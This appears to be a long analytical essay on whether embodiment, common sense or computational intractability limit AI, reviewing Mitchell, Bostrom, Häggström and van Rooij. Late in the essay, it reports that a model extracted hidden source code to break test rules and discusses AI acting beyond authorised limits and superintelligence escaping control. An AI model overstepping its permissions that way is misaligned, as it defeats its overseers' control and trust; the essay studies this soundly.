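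Images should help most with the features most closely tied to vision, so to estimate what images contributed, the researchers measured how strongly people's ratings for each feature correlated with their ratings of how visual the words were. This measure accounted for 70 percent of the variation across features in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5, and 26 percent of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), a preprint of the study, reports that the correlation between the models' and people's ratings of how visual a word is rose from 0.27 for GPT-3.5 to 0.76 for GPT-4. For actions of the foot and leg, it rose from 0.38 to 0.58.

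These comparisons suggest that images helped, but GPT-4 was a newer and generally better model than GPT-3.5, and its developers had published little about how they trained it. A proper experiment would train two otherwise identical models, one with images and one without.

Later work suggests the models' poor results may not be permanent. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, further training on people's ratings of English words. They measured how far apart each pair of words was in the model's ratings and in people's. The correlation between the two sets of distances rose from 0.19 to 0.72 after the training. Training on Dutch ratings instead raised it to 0.58 for English words. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, but the model also got better at rating movements.

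The model had no body before or after this training, and it learned from numbers supplied by people who have bodies. A version that Wu and colleagues trained on questions and answers improved much less at giving ratings, so the skill depends heavily on the form of the training. The successful versions may mostly have learned how people fill in this kind of questionnaire.

The questionnaire measures how closely a model's concepts resemble ours, but forecasters need to know whether a lack of sensory experience makes a model worse at tasks. A model could misjudge how much people use their torsos with flowers and still give excellent advice on growing them. Chalmers cites some early evidence that lacking sensory experience often doesn't hurt performance. OpenAI tested versions of GPT-4 with and without images on law exams and other standardised tests, and the versions usually scored the same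 or nearly the same.

### Other people's bodies

Text-only models may do so well because the people who wrote the text had bodies. In *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, a commentary on the study by Xu and colleagues, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) ask how much sensory experience language already contains. If it contains a lot, a model can learn from people's experience without acting in the world itself, although those people would still have had to act in it.

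Chalmers describes research in which models trained on text about colours or directions arranged them in nearly the same way as models that also used images. Pavlick (2023), in *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, argues that if researchers cannot measure a difference between models with and without sensory grounding, they have little basis for claiming that grounding matters.

A body could still make learning faster. Xu and colleagues mention an estimate that GPT-3's training text would take a person 20,000 years to read, while children learn to speak from a tiny fraction of that much language. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a body, because children also differ from GPT-3 in how their brains learn. But if a body greatly reduces the amount of language a learner needs, developers who rely on text could run out of it before reaching human-level AI.

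### Learning by pushing things over

Another reply to Mitchell in 2021 was that AI systems could already perceive and act. Multimodal models, which handle more than one kind of input, connected pictures with words. Game-playing agents observed a situation, chose a move and saw what happened.

This is a good reply if embodiment requires only perceiving and acting. By that standard, though, a chess program that reads the board and moves a piece has a body, and AI met the requirement long before Mitchell wrote. If a body must also get hungry or feel pain, no existing AI system has one, but the evidence about colour words and pens gives no reason to think that intelligence needs hunger or pain. Anyone who says that AI needs a body should specify which features of a body it needs and for which tasks.

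A commenter on the LessWrong review proposed that a body lets a learner run experiments. A baby who pushes one block and leaves another alone can see what the push did, whereas someone watching thousands of hours of video has to work out which of many changes mattered. The commenter thought AI would need this kind of experience to become good at using tools, but a robot or an accurate simulation could provide it. The body would not have to look human, and the system could learn from the results later.

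This proposal is the most useful for forecasting because researchers can test it. They could give one model ordinary text and video about simple objects, give a second model records of another system's experiments, and let a third run its own experiments. All three would then predict what happens to unfamiliar objects. If the second did as well as the third, one group of robots could collect data for every model, and requiring a body would add only a modest expense. If only the third did well, each new system might need its own long period of practice.

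Software agents can already experiment by writing code and running it to see whether it works. In ARC-AGI-3, they also had to find out what the controls did by trying them. By the commenter's standard, these agents have part of what a body provides, though only in software environments.

### A thinker with no senses

Chalmers addresses the strongest claim, that thought is impossible without senses or a body. Critics often argue that language models can't think because they lack senses and genuine thought requires senses. Chalmers rejects the premise that genuine thought requires senses.

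Chalmers asks us to imagine a "pure thinker", which has never been able to sense anything and has no mental images. It might judge that one plus one is two, then prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers. Chalmers finds no contradiction in this description. He holds that if we can conceive of something, we should treat it as possible unless we find a particular reason not to, and he looks for such reasons in theories of the mind.

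One theory that could rule out a pure thinker is that all concepts consist partly of sensory experience. This is plausible for "red" but much less so for "two". Another is that all thinking involves the body. Chalmers thinks some thinking probably does, but the theory would have to be true of all thinking to rule out a pure thinker.

A pure thinker would not fully grasp what red is or know how to ride a bicycle, and it would have trouble thinking about a particular person it had never encountered. Language would remove some of these limits. A thinker that could read might learn about Barack Obama from sentences about him, as most of us did, because the people who wrote those sentences provide a connection to him.

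*Language writ large* (2025) takes the opposing view that language models cannot connect words with things in the world at all. It suggests that their apparent understanding may come from constraints built into language, which show up only in very large amounts of text. The two sides disagree about what the models' words mean, but both accept that the models perform surprisingly well, so someone forecasting performance doesn't have to settle the disagreement.

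The weakest step in Chalmers's argument is the inference from what we can conceive of to what is possible. People could once conceive of water that wasn't H₂O, because they didn't know what water was. Thinking might likewise depend on the senses in some way that nobody has discovered, and Chalmers admits that he can't exclude this. Still, the burden of proof is on those who say that a body is necessary, and they haven't identified what the dependence would be. Chalmers gives forecasters a reason not to say "never", but even if a pure thinker is possible in principle, nobody may be able to build one for centuries.

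### Repairing a dishwasher

In 2026 Mitchell restated her objection, arguing that cognitive and physical intelligence can't be cleanly separated. Her example was following instructions for repairing a dishwasher. This claim is more plausible than saying that all intelligence needs a body, and it directly challenges forecasters who set a date for "cognitive" work and leave robots for later.

Reading repair instructions looks like cognitive work, and a language model can explain every step, but carrying out the repair also takes thought. To remove a drain pump, for example, a person has to recognise it in a dark, wet space, notice that a clip is stuck rather than locked, and judge how hard they can pull without breaking the plastic. Much of this thinking happens while they work and depends on what their hands feel.

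An experiment could measure how far the two kinds of intelligence come apart. Researchers would plant the same faults in many dishwashers and vary who directs the repair and who carries it out. The director would be either an experienced technician or an AI model, working through a camera. The hands would belong to either a person with no repair experience or a robot. Suppose the technician succeeds 90 percent of the time with the person's hands and 45 percent with the robot's, and the model succeeds 80 percent of the time with the person's:

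| | Person's hands | Robot's hands |
|---|---|---|
| Technician directs | 90% | 45% |
| AI model directs | 80% | ? |

When the model directs the person's hands, it does eight-ninths as well as the technician. If directing and handling are separate abilities, the model should also do about eight-ninths as well as the technician with the robot, or about 40 percent. A result near 10 percent would support Mitchell, because the model would be failing in a way that could not be predicted from its results with the person and the technician's results with the robot.

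The person's common sense could spoil the comparison, because someone who turns off the water without being told has supplied a step the model left out. The researchers would have to ask people to do only what the director says, and count the times they do more. If the model needed very little of this help, forecasters could reasonably predict when AI will be able to direct a repair, without first predicting when a robot will be able to carry one out.

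## Common sense, emotions and the objection to single-minded superintelligence

In her 2021 essay, Mitchell treats common sense, such as knowing to turn off the water before taking a dishwasher apart, as the obstacle that has always stalled AI. She also uses it to challenge two famous warnings about superintelligence, an intellect that far surpasses people in virtually every field. The warnings describe a machine that pursues one literal goal whatever the consequences, and Mitchell doubts that anything so intelligent could be so single-minded.

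### What the term covers

Mitchell takes common sense to include vast everyday knowledge and the ability to use it to recognise a situation, predict what will happen and decide what to do. She thinks machines would need the basic knowledge infants have of space, time, causes, objects and other agents. They would also have to form general concepts from particular cases and draw analogies with past experience. By 2021, researchers had tried to write such knowledge out in logic and, later, to train neural networks to acquire it, but Mitchell wrote that year that no one yet knew how to capture it in a machine.

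She also remarks that "common sense" has become an umbrella term for whatever AI systems are missing. Used that way, the claim that common sense is an obstacle can't be tested, because machines will lack it by definition until they can do everything. A fair test needs criteria for success that are set in advance.

### The trophy and the suitcase

The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed such a test in 2010, the Winograd Schema Challenge. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two, which changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too large", "it" refers to the trophy. If "small" replaces "large", "it" refers to the suitcase. The program is given one sentence from the pair, chosen at random, and has to identify what the pronoun refers to. A program that relies on a clue unaffected by the changed word will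 pick the same noun for both sentences, so it will be right only half the time.

Some schemas require knowledge of people. In one, Bob has paid for Charlie's college education and Charlie acts as though it never happened. The program has to identify who is "hurt" in one version and who is "ungrateful" in the other.

At a 2016 contest on Winograd schemas, no program did much better than chance. By November 2019, a language model with extra training on similar problems got 90 percent right. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, concluded that solving the schemas is no substitute for common-sense reasoning, let alone intelligence. Two of them, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, had helped develop the challenge.

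Several researchers had predicted the test's weaknesses before machines passed it, so rejecting it afterward is not necessarily moving the goalposts. Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Davis in February 2011 that the challenge would inspire clever tricks for one narrow kind of problem but no progress on understanding. Ed Hovy thought a smart graduate student could probably solve it, and Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the first system that did much better than chance.

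The designers had tried to exclude sentences that a program could solve by word association. For example, they would have rejected a sentence about a racecar passing a school bus because it was going "so fast", since "racecar" and "fast" often occur together. But they had no precise way to check for subtler associations, and a language model learns many of these from its training text. The 90 percent score was therefore weak evidence that the models had common sense, though it was not evidence that they had none.

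Kocijan and colleagues also recall that the test had seemed so promising because its creators believed a system able to reason with the knowledge behind the schemas would know much more, and would have a way to learn still more. This is close to the inference Mitchell criticises in her first fallacy, although the test's creators doubted the AI of their day.

### Driving fifty metres

In February 2026, a simple question spread on social media. Someone wants to wash their car, and the car wash is 50 metres away. Should they walk or drive? They should drive, because otherwise the car will still be at home.

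Wunderlich (2026), in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, reports a test in which Opper, a company that sells tools for using AI models, asked each model the question ten times. Five models chose driving, the correct answer, every time, and 33 never did. The models were right in 20 percent of the 530 attempts. When 10,000 people answered the same question, 71.5 percent chose driving. That is low for such an obvious question, perhaps because some people pressed a button without thinking. The models' average is a poor guide to the best AI of the time because it includes many small and older models.

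Some of the right answers came with strange reasons. Perplexity's model Sonar recommended driving on its first attempt, on the grounds that walking burns calories and producing the food to replace them would pollute more than the short drive. In ten later attempts, it gave the same argument but recommended walking.

Wrong answers don't always come from missing knowledge. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) found that about a tenth of the wrong answers included the fact that the car had to be at the car wash but still recommended walking. The instructions that come with the question can also greatly affect accuracy. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 100 times out of 100 when a short prompt had it reason in fixed steps. When the same steps were placed inside two longer prompts, it was right 6 times out of 20 with one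 and 0 out of 20 with the other.

A model might also choose driving merely because that seems the safer option. To find out, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, wrote 100 pairs of questions in which a small edit removes the hidden requirement. In one pair, the edit changes a couch, which is too heavy to carry, to a lamp. The table shows how often four of the ten models they tested, and the people who checked the questions, chose the action that the requirement calls for:

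| | Requirement applies | Requirement removed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 88 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 82 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 61 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 41 points |
| People | 96% | 10% | 87 points |

The differences come from unrounded figures. A model that always chose the cautious action would get 100 percent in the first column and a difference of zero. The best model did about as well as people by this measure. The human result is somewhat inflated, because the researchers kept only the pairs on which their raters largely agreed.

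The models did worst when an object had to be at the destination. Their answers met this requirement 73 percent of the time, compared with 92 to 100 percent for the other kinds of requirement. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models chose driving only 46 percent of the time on average.

Li and colleagues also varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres for seven models whose internal probabilities they could read. The distance shouldn't matter, since the car has to be there in every case. But all seven models' preference for walking weakened as the distance grew, much as it did for a trip to a coffee shop. The need for the car lowered that preference by roughly the same amount at every distance. Six of the models favoured walking at short distances and switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.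 The models seem to have weighed a strict requirement against other considerations.

A larger set of tests covers physical facts, causes and social rules. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, gave 12 models 1,145 requests that were impossible to fulfil but included numbers that made them look like calculation problems. Examples include carrying water in a slotted spoon, preventing yesterday's rain by buying umbrellas today, and paying with a photograph of banknotes. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, pointed out the problem and declined 54.8 percent of the time. GLM-5.1 did so 27.1 percent of the time, went ahead without raising the problem 28.6 percent of the time, and recognised the problem but went ahead anyway 44 percent of the time.

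We can't infer much about everyday use from these rates, because Wu and colleagues selected requests that had already made a strong model fail. Some models may also have been humouring the user, as a person might when a child asks how many spoonfuls of water would fill a bath. But when the researchers asked for the relevant facts without the misleading task, the models could often give them.

Mitchell's definition requires a system to use its knowledge as well as have it, so current models meet the definition only in part. Calling common sense a barrier is less accurate than it was in 2021, because models have acquired a great deal of it and now fail unevenly. The remaining failures could still hold back long projects. If a job has 20 unstated requirements and an agent independently meets each one 95 percent of the time, it will meet all 20 in only 36 percent of such jobs.

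### What children do

Mitchell suggests learning from how young children develop common sense, and notes that Alan Turing proposed simulating a child's mind in 1950. The psychologist Alison Gopnik has compared children with AI for many years. Her *What Children Can Do and AI Can't* (2026) illustrates the limits of AI with stories about a golem, stone soup and a digital child.

Gopnik argues that children learn much as scientists do, by forming ideas about what causes what and trying them out. In her best-known experiments, preschool children work out which blocks make a box light up when placed on top of it. A language model gets most of its knowledge of causes from text in which people have reported what they found, so it can repeat many discoveries without having the habits that led to them.

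This contrast was sharper before AI agents could run experiments. Agents playing ARC-AGI-3 did explore, but every game had levels to win, and the agents began with everything they had learned from text. A child in a kitchen chooses what to investigate, often just to see what happens. If that curiosity is what makes children such good learners, developers may have to give machines something like a child's drives as well as similar opportunities to explore.

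### Paperclips and carbon dioxide

Mitchell also disagrees with the philosopher Nick Bostrom about whether intelligence requires human drives. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that, in principle, how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what its final goal could be. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and by intelligence he roughly means skill at finding ways to reach goals. His famous example is a superintelligent machine whose only final goal is to make paperclips. It invents ingenious ways of making them and uses up all the Earth's resources.

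Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who accepts the thesis, imagines a superintelligent climate control system. Its job is to return carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels, and it concludes that the way to do this is to "reduce the human population to zero".

The orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the EA Forum, criticises people for defending this modest claim and then writing as if they had shown that hostile AI is likely. Someone could accept that a paperclip maximiser is possible and still think that nobody will ever build one, even by accident.

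Mitchell objects that both examples combine superintelligence with a lack of basic common sense. Her argument seems to be this:

1. A superintelligence would need common sense.
2. In people, common sense comes in one package with emotions, desires and cultural values.
3. The same would be true of any intelligent system.
4. So a superintelligence could not pursue an alien goal single-mindedly.

She writes that it is "not at all clear" that these attributes can be separated. This stops short of asserting the conclusion, and may mean only that Bostrom and Russell have taken too much for granted. It is a rather weak reply to a claim about what is possible in principle.

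### Knowing what people want

Bostrom and Russell can accept the first premise. A machine trying to turn the Earth into paperclips would have to understand factories, governments and frightened people, or someone would soon switch it off. Russell's climate system could kill everyone while knowing that nobody wanted to die for the sake of the climate.

The premise looks damaging because "common sense" can mean either knowledge of how the world works or good judgment about what is worth doing. Killing everyone to reduce carbon dioxide would show terrible judgment, but not necessarily a lack of knowledge. A superintelligence would need the knowledge, but to argue that it would also need the judgment is to assume that intelligence brings decent goals with it, which Bostrom denies.

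Sociopaths are evidence against the second premise, at least as it applies to concern for others. Many understand well what other people want and feel, and use that knowledge to exploit them. But they still want familiar things such as money, status and excitement. They show that common sense can exist without much concern for other people, but not that it can exist in a mind that cares only about paperclips.

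The third premise has the least support. The LessWrong post *Review of “Why AI is Harder Than We Think”* accepts that human reasoning is intertwined with biases and emotions but sees no reason why a machine's must be. MuZero has no cultural belief that dying is bad, yet it plays some Atari games better than people do. This shows that a system can be skilled in a small world without having human values, but mastering a video game takes far less common sense than running a country.

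The reviewer also points out that systems trained on human data pick up human biases by default. The reviewer meant this to show that machines could easily acquire whatever cultural knowledge intelligence requires, but it also supports Mitchell's objection. If developers train a machine on an enormous record of what people care about, the machine may come to act on some of the same concerns. A commenter on the review suggested recasting her objection as a claim that it would be very hard to produce a pure paperclip maximiser from data made by humans. That version is much easier to defend because it is about which goals are likely and doesn't dispute the orthogonality thesis.

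### Whether a superintelligence would question its goal

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reach a conclusion like Mitchell's without appealing to emotions. They examine an argument that superintelligent AI threatens humanity's existence, which rests on two premises: (1) such AI is a realistic prospect and would escape human control, and (2) any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They think each premise is true, but for a different sense of "intelligence". To escape our control, a machine would need a higher level of the general intelligence that people have. The second premise holds for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways to achieve a given goal. People, who have general intelligence, can also ask whether their goals are worth pursuing.

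Müller and Cannon illustrate this with an imagined superintelligent successor to AlphaGo. Those who warn about AI expect it to realise that it could win by robbing a bank and bribing its opponent, or that it can't win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon ask why it would never also realise that some things matter more than winning at Go. They find it arbitrary to suppose that it would think about so much outside the game but never question its own goal.

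The mathematician Olle Häggström replied within months in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its goal, but asks what standard it would use to judge the alternatives. Suppose a paperclip maximiser considers devoting itself to ecosystems instead. While it is deciding, its goal is still to maximise paperclips, so it will choose whichever option produces more of them, which will nearly always be keeping its present goal.

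Häggström describes an exception. A more powerful AI threatens to destroy the machine and every paperclip it can find, but offers to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, the size of a Swedish mountain, if the machine adopts the preservation of ecosystems as its goal. The machine accepts and changes its goal because doing so leads to more paperclips, not because of any moral insight.

He answers the question about Go by noting that Müller and Cannon might call a thought accessible if the machine can consider it, or only if the machine will accept it as true. The machine can certainly consider whether killing everyone would be bad, but it may not conclude that it would be, since more intelligence makes an agent less likely to accept false statements, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "bad" means "leads to fewer victories at Go", killing everyone need not be bad. If "bad" means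 "against the Ten Commandments", the machine can see that killing everyone is bad and remain indifferent.

Häggström admits that objective morality could defeat this reply, but only if three disputed claims are all true. These are that some moral truths don't depend on anyone's goals, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that knowing them compels the agent to act on them. He is sceptical, but thinks we should give the combination some probability. If the risk of catastrophe would otherwise be 10 percent, a 30 percent chance that all three claims are true and would remove the danger lowers the risk to 7 percent. Even this may be too hopeful, because the true morality might not favour human survival.

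Häggström's argument is stronger than Mitchell's if the machine has one clear final goal and judges everything by it, but that is a large assumption. He doubts that people have such goals, and the goals we think we have do change when we reflect on them. A machine that learned from human examples might have a similar mix of aims, with no single standard to protect. Prompted by comments from Stuart Armstrong, Häggström discusses a middle position, in which an AI that reflects on its goals could end up with one of a limited number of sets of goals. On that view, Mitchell's objection would be a reason to expect human culture to narrow the range.

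### What recent systems add

Language models have much of the everyday knowledge that the machines in the thought experiments seem to lack. A current chatbot can easily explain why someone who asks for less carbon dioxide doesn't want human extinction. This counts against the picture of a brilliant machine that takes every instruction literally because it doesn't know what people mean.

In 2026, some AI systems nevertheless acted outside what their developers had authorised. In one fairly mild case, GPT-5.6 Sol broke the rules during METR's tests, extracting hidden source code to get a result. Such a system may have failed to apply something it knew, as models do with the car wash question. Or it may have recognised that an action was off limits and taken it anyway, much as GLM-5.1 recognised impossible requests and carried on. A clearer reminder of the rules might fix the first failure but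 not the second, so developers would need different remedies.

Either way, broad knowledge of what people want does not reliably keep a system within the limits they set. The incidents are much weaker evidence for a machine like Bostrom's, because a system can overstep during an assigned task without having one fixed goal that overrides everything else. Mitchell could also fairly reply that none of these systems is a superintelligence, and that their common sense is still incomplete. But a system can do serious damage with access it was never meant to have without being superintelligent or single-minded.

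## The claim that human-like intelligence cannot feasibly be learned from data

Six researchers led by the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij claim to prove that no feasible method can produce human-like cognition by learning from data about human behaviour (van Rooij, Guest et al., 2024, *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*). This is a much stronger claim than Mitchell's. She thinks AI is harder than forecasters expect, but she doesn't claim that the people building it must fail.

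Proponents of this claim accept that thinking is a kind of computation, and therefore that a program that thinks as people do could exist. But they argue that nobody could find it in a realistic amount of time.

### Problems that outgrow any computer

Suppose a host has conditions for a party, such as "invite Anna or Ben, or leave out Carl", and wants a guest list that satisfies all of them. The simplest method is to try every possible list, but each extra guest doubles the number of lists. The table compares this with an imaginary method that takes n³ steps for n guests, on a computer that does a billion steps a second:

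| Guests | Trying every list | A method that takes n³ steps |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 second | 0.00003 seconds |
| 60 | 37 years | 0.0002 seconds |
| 100 | 40 trillion years | 0.001 seconds |

A computer a thousand times faster could try every list for only about ten more guests in the same time.

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n³. The party problem, called satisfiability or SAT, is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check, including many in scheduling and packing. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.

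NP-hardness is about the worst cases, and many particular cases are easy. For example, if every condition mentions at most two guests, a fast method works for any number of guests.

### Dr. Ingenia's task

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI using machine learning. They represent each situation as a string of n binary digits and each behaviour as another string. B is the set of possible behaviours, and B_s is the subset that a person might display in situation s.

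Dr. Ingenia can draw sample pairs of situations and behaviours from a distribution D, which sets how often each pair turns up. The samples contain no errors. She also has a limit, K, on the length of her program. She must find a program A, no longer than K, for which

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

The left side is the probability that the program does something human-like in a randomly drawn situation. The fraction on the right is the probability that a randomly chosen behaviour is human-like, and ε(n) is the margin by which the left side must exceed it. This margin can be small, but it can't shrink faster than some fixed power of 1/n.

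For example, if there are eight possible behaviours and two are human-like in each situation, a random choice is right 25 percent of the time. With n = 100 and a margin of 1/n², the program has to be right only 25.01 percent of the time. Dr. Ingenia needs only a small probability, δ(n), of finding such a program on each attempt, as long as that probability also doesn't shrink too quickly.

She can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet, but it must be fast in the sense above. The paper argues that real engineers have messier data and a higher standard to meet, so their task must be at least as hard as hers. It also assumes that every candidate program runs quickly, so its result would hold even if human thinking is easy to compute, because the difficulty lies in finding the program.

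### From a fast learner to a contradiction

The proof relies on an artificial problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The task is to examine samples that each pair a string of digits with a yes or a no, and decide whether a short, fast program predicts every answer perfectly or no program of that length does noticeably better than a coin toss. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that this problem is intractable under standard assumptions about NP-hard problems.

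Van Rooij and colleagues show that a fast method for Dr. Ingenia's task would solve it:

1. Suppose that Dr. Ingenia has a fast learning method.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance, and give her method the strings as situations and the answers as behaviours.
3. Test the program it produces on fresh samples.
4. Repeat this many times and keep the program that does best.
5. If that program clearly beats a coin toss, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

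By assumption, Dr. Ingenia's method will eventually find a program that beats chance if a perfect program exists. It can't find one if no program of the permitted length beats chance. Repeating the method makes up for its low success rate. If it works once in a hundred attempts, the probability that it fails 500 times in a row is less than 1 percent. Testing a program on 100,000 fresh samples is enough to distinguish 51 percent accuracy from 50 percent.

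All these steps are fast, so together they would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result. The paper concludes that Dr. Ingenia's fast method can't exist and calls this the Ingenia Theorem.

### Decoys and inevitability

Van Rooij and colleagues use the theorem to argue against companies that present AGI as inevitable. They argue that nobody can promise to find AGI without a feasible way to search for it, and that the theorem rules out any such way. They consider it astronomically unlikely that a system built in the next few decades will be anything like a human mind, or even like one substantial part of it, such as language or reasoning. Building the parts separately wouldn't help, they say, because a feasible way to build and combine them would be a feasible way to build the whole.

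They also conclude that AI systems are bad models of the mind. They call them "decoys" because they look human until tested carefully. They also reject "makeism", their name for the belief that building a mind is enough to explain it. Cognitive scientists can still use the theory of computation to check whether a proposed explanation of the mind is possible.

Even if the theorem applied to human behaviour, the conclusion that human-level AI is not inevitable would not contradict most forecasts. A forecaster who gives it a 50 percent chance by 2050 is not claiming that it is inevitable.

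The authors also say that AI systems will be wrong in "exponentially many situations", but these may be a small fraction of all situations. There are 2¹⁰⁰ strings of 100 binary digits, so a program that fails on one in a billion of them fails on about 2⁷⁰.

### Whose behaviour the theorem covers

The most important objection comes from Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), he points out that the paper he criticizes uses D for two different things. When the paper introduces Dr. Ingenia, D describes what people do, but in the proof it can be almost any distribution. The appendix requires her method to work "regardless of the distribution".

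The proof needs this stronger requirement because step 2 gives her method the data from Perfect-vs-Chance, which are unrelated to human behaviour. A method that learned human behaviour well might fail on those data, and then there would be no contradiction. Guerzhoy concludes that the proof shows only that no fast method can learn everything that a fast program can do, which researchers have known since the 1980s.

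The No Free Lunch theorem, which LeCun and his co-authors used against general intelligence, has the same structure. Lecture notes from the University of British Columbia point out that the distribution on which a learning method does badly can change with the number of samples, so there need not be a single distribution on which the method does badly at every sample size. Ruling out human-like AI would require showing that every fast method does badly on one particular distribution, that of human behaviour.

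Guerzhoy compares this argument to calling a particular SAT problem (checking whether a set of logical conditions can all be met) intractable because SAT in general is NP-hard. For example, a party host might have only conditions about pairs of guests, and SAT problems of that kind can be solved efficiently.

Human behaviour has structure. Chess players follow the rules of chess, and people rarely produce random strings of letters. Developers can use this structure by giving a learning method an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some solutions over others. Image-recognition networks, for example, often have designs that suit the structure of natural images. Guerzhoy accepts that nobody may ever find the right biases for human-like intelligence, and doesn't claim to have shown that such intelligence can be learned from data.

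The low standard for success makes the mismatch easier to see. Suppose a situation is the start of an English sentence and the behaviour is the next word the writer chose. About one word in twenty is "the", so a program that always answers "the" is right about 5 percent of the time. A random choice from 50,000 words would be right 0.002 percent of the time. Whenever some behaviours are noticeably more common than others, a program can beat chance by always giving the most common one. The hard cases of Perfect-vs-Chance can't contain even this simple pattern, but human behaviour has many such patterns. The argument could be revised to require much greater accuracy, but that would take a new proof about human behaviour.

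They have a partial answer, which is that the proof doesn't let D be completely arbitrary. A fast process must be able to generate samples from it, which fits their assumption that human thinking is a feasible computation. Guerzhoy replies that this condition is far too weak, since it also allows distributions full of strings that no person would produce.

Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch website about language and literature, reports a more cautious version of the theorem from a talk by van Rooij. In that version, learning a model of human cognition is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". This version is much easier to defend, but engineers make additional assumptions whenever they choose a network's design.

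### Whether people could have repaired the proof by being difficult

Guerzhoy also considers a way to rescue the argument. People can carry out step-by-step procedures, including some that scramble information so thoroughly that no fast method is likely to learn the pattern. If human behaviour includes enough of these procedures, part of it may be unlearnable.

He doubts that this would show much. People usually need pen and paper for complicated procedures, and a learner that sees the intermediate steps has a much easier task. Hiding the steps can make the task impossible for uninteresting reasons. For example, if someone encodes a message with a secret list of random digits and uses the list only once, no person or machine without the list can predict the coded message, so failing at this does not make a machine less capable than a person.

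A machine can also handle coded messages sensibly without breaking the code. Fortnow argues in *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?* that models cope with complex systems by using probability. For example, a model that can't predict the next digit of a coded message can still learn that every digit is equally likely.

### Things that people and machines already learn

If the proof ruled out human-like AI, it would also rule out tasks that machines have already learned. Guerzhoy notes that the proof doesn't depend on the behaviours being human. The situations could be photographs from ImageNet, a large collection that researchers use to test image recognition, and the behaviours could be their labels. Neural networks learned to classify those photographs well in 2012.

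The authors could reply that such networks are decoys too, since they make errors that people don't. This reply doesn't apply to Guerzhoy's other example, in which the task is to separate images whose average brightness is below 128, on a scale from 0 to 255, from those above it. A program only has to average some numbers, and learning to do this is obviously tractable.

The formal problem doesn't exclude the brightness task, though van Rooij and colleagues might dismiss it as trivial because they say their argument is about general abilities that cover an unlimited range of situations. To rule out trivial cases, they require only that Dr. Ingenia's programming language be rich enough to express things like neural networks. Such a language can still express a simple program, and the requirement doesn't limit how simple the data can be.

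Children are an even bigger problem for the argument. By watching and listening to other people, they learn within a few years to behave in human-like ways in new situations. If thinking is computation, so is a child's learning, and Dr. Ingenia may use any method, including that one. The paper's remark that human thinking may be easy to compute doesn't address this, because it is about running a finished mind, not acquiring one.

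Proponents of this claim could answer that evolution gives a child a great deal to start with. This is a good reason to think engineers may take a very long time to find a comparable method, but it doesn't show that no such method exists.

In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism in the Language of the Theory of Computation*, Guerzhoy (2026) argues that if no physical process can feasibly produce creatures with human-level language, our own evolution was an exponentially unlikely accident. He would sooner doubt the standard assumption that NP-hard problems have no fast solution than accept that conclusion. A third possibility is that evolution may have solved an easier case of the problem, as his earlier objection would suggest. Evolution also didn't work by copying behaviour from samples, so its success doesn't directly answer a claim about learning from human data.

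Against Professional Philosophy's *Intractability in Cognitive Science* (2025) describes a 2021 paper in which van Rooij, Patricia Rich and two colleagues apply similar reasoning to their own field. They argue that working out people's mental processes from their behaviour is intractable, and in some cases impossible to compute, even with perfect data. They recommend slow, careful theorising rather than giving up, and say that nobody can automate either the creation or the explanation of minds. But if scientists can make progress on an intractable problem by thinking carefully about particular cases, engineers may be able to do the same.

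The dispute continued in 2026, when Guerzhoy's critique appeared in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the theorem. In *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, van Rooij and Guest (2026) again say the theorem shows that AI systems can't realistically scale up to human cognition. Van Rooij told Radboud University that researchers can't rely on AI "as if it's a cheat code".

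### What a sound proof would mean for forecasts

If someone did prove that human behaviour itself is intractable to learn, forecasters who extrapolate from recent progress would have a serious problem. If each extra digit needed to describe a situation doubled the computation needed for learning, and computing power doubled every year, developers could handle only one more digit each year. Progress that had looked rapid on simple situations could become very slow on complicated ones.

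We still couldn't tell from the proof when that would happen. An algorithm that takes 2^(n/1000) steps is exponential, but it needs only 1,024 steps when n is 10,000. When n is 100,000, it needs 2¹⁰⁰ steps, which is infeasible. A forecaster would need to know both how quickly the number of steps grows and how complicated the situations in ordinary human life are, and an NP-hardness result doesn't establish either.

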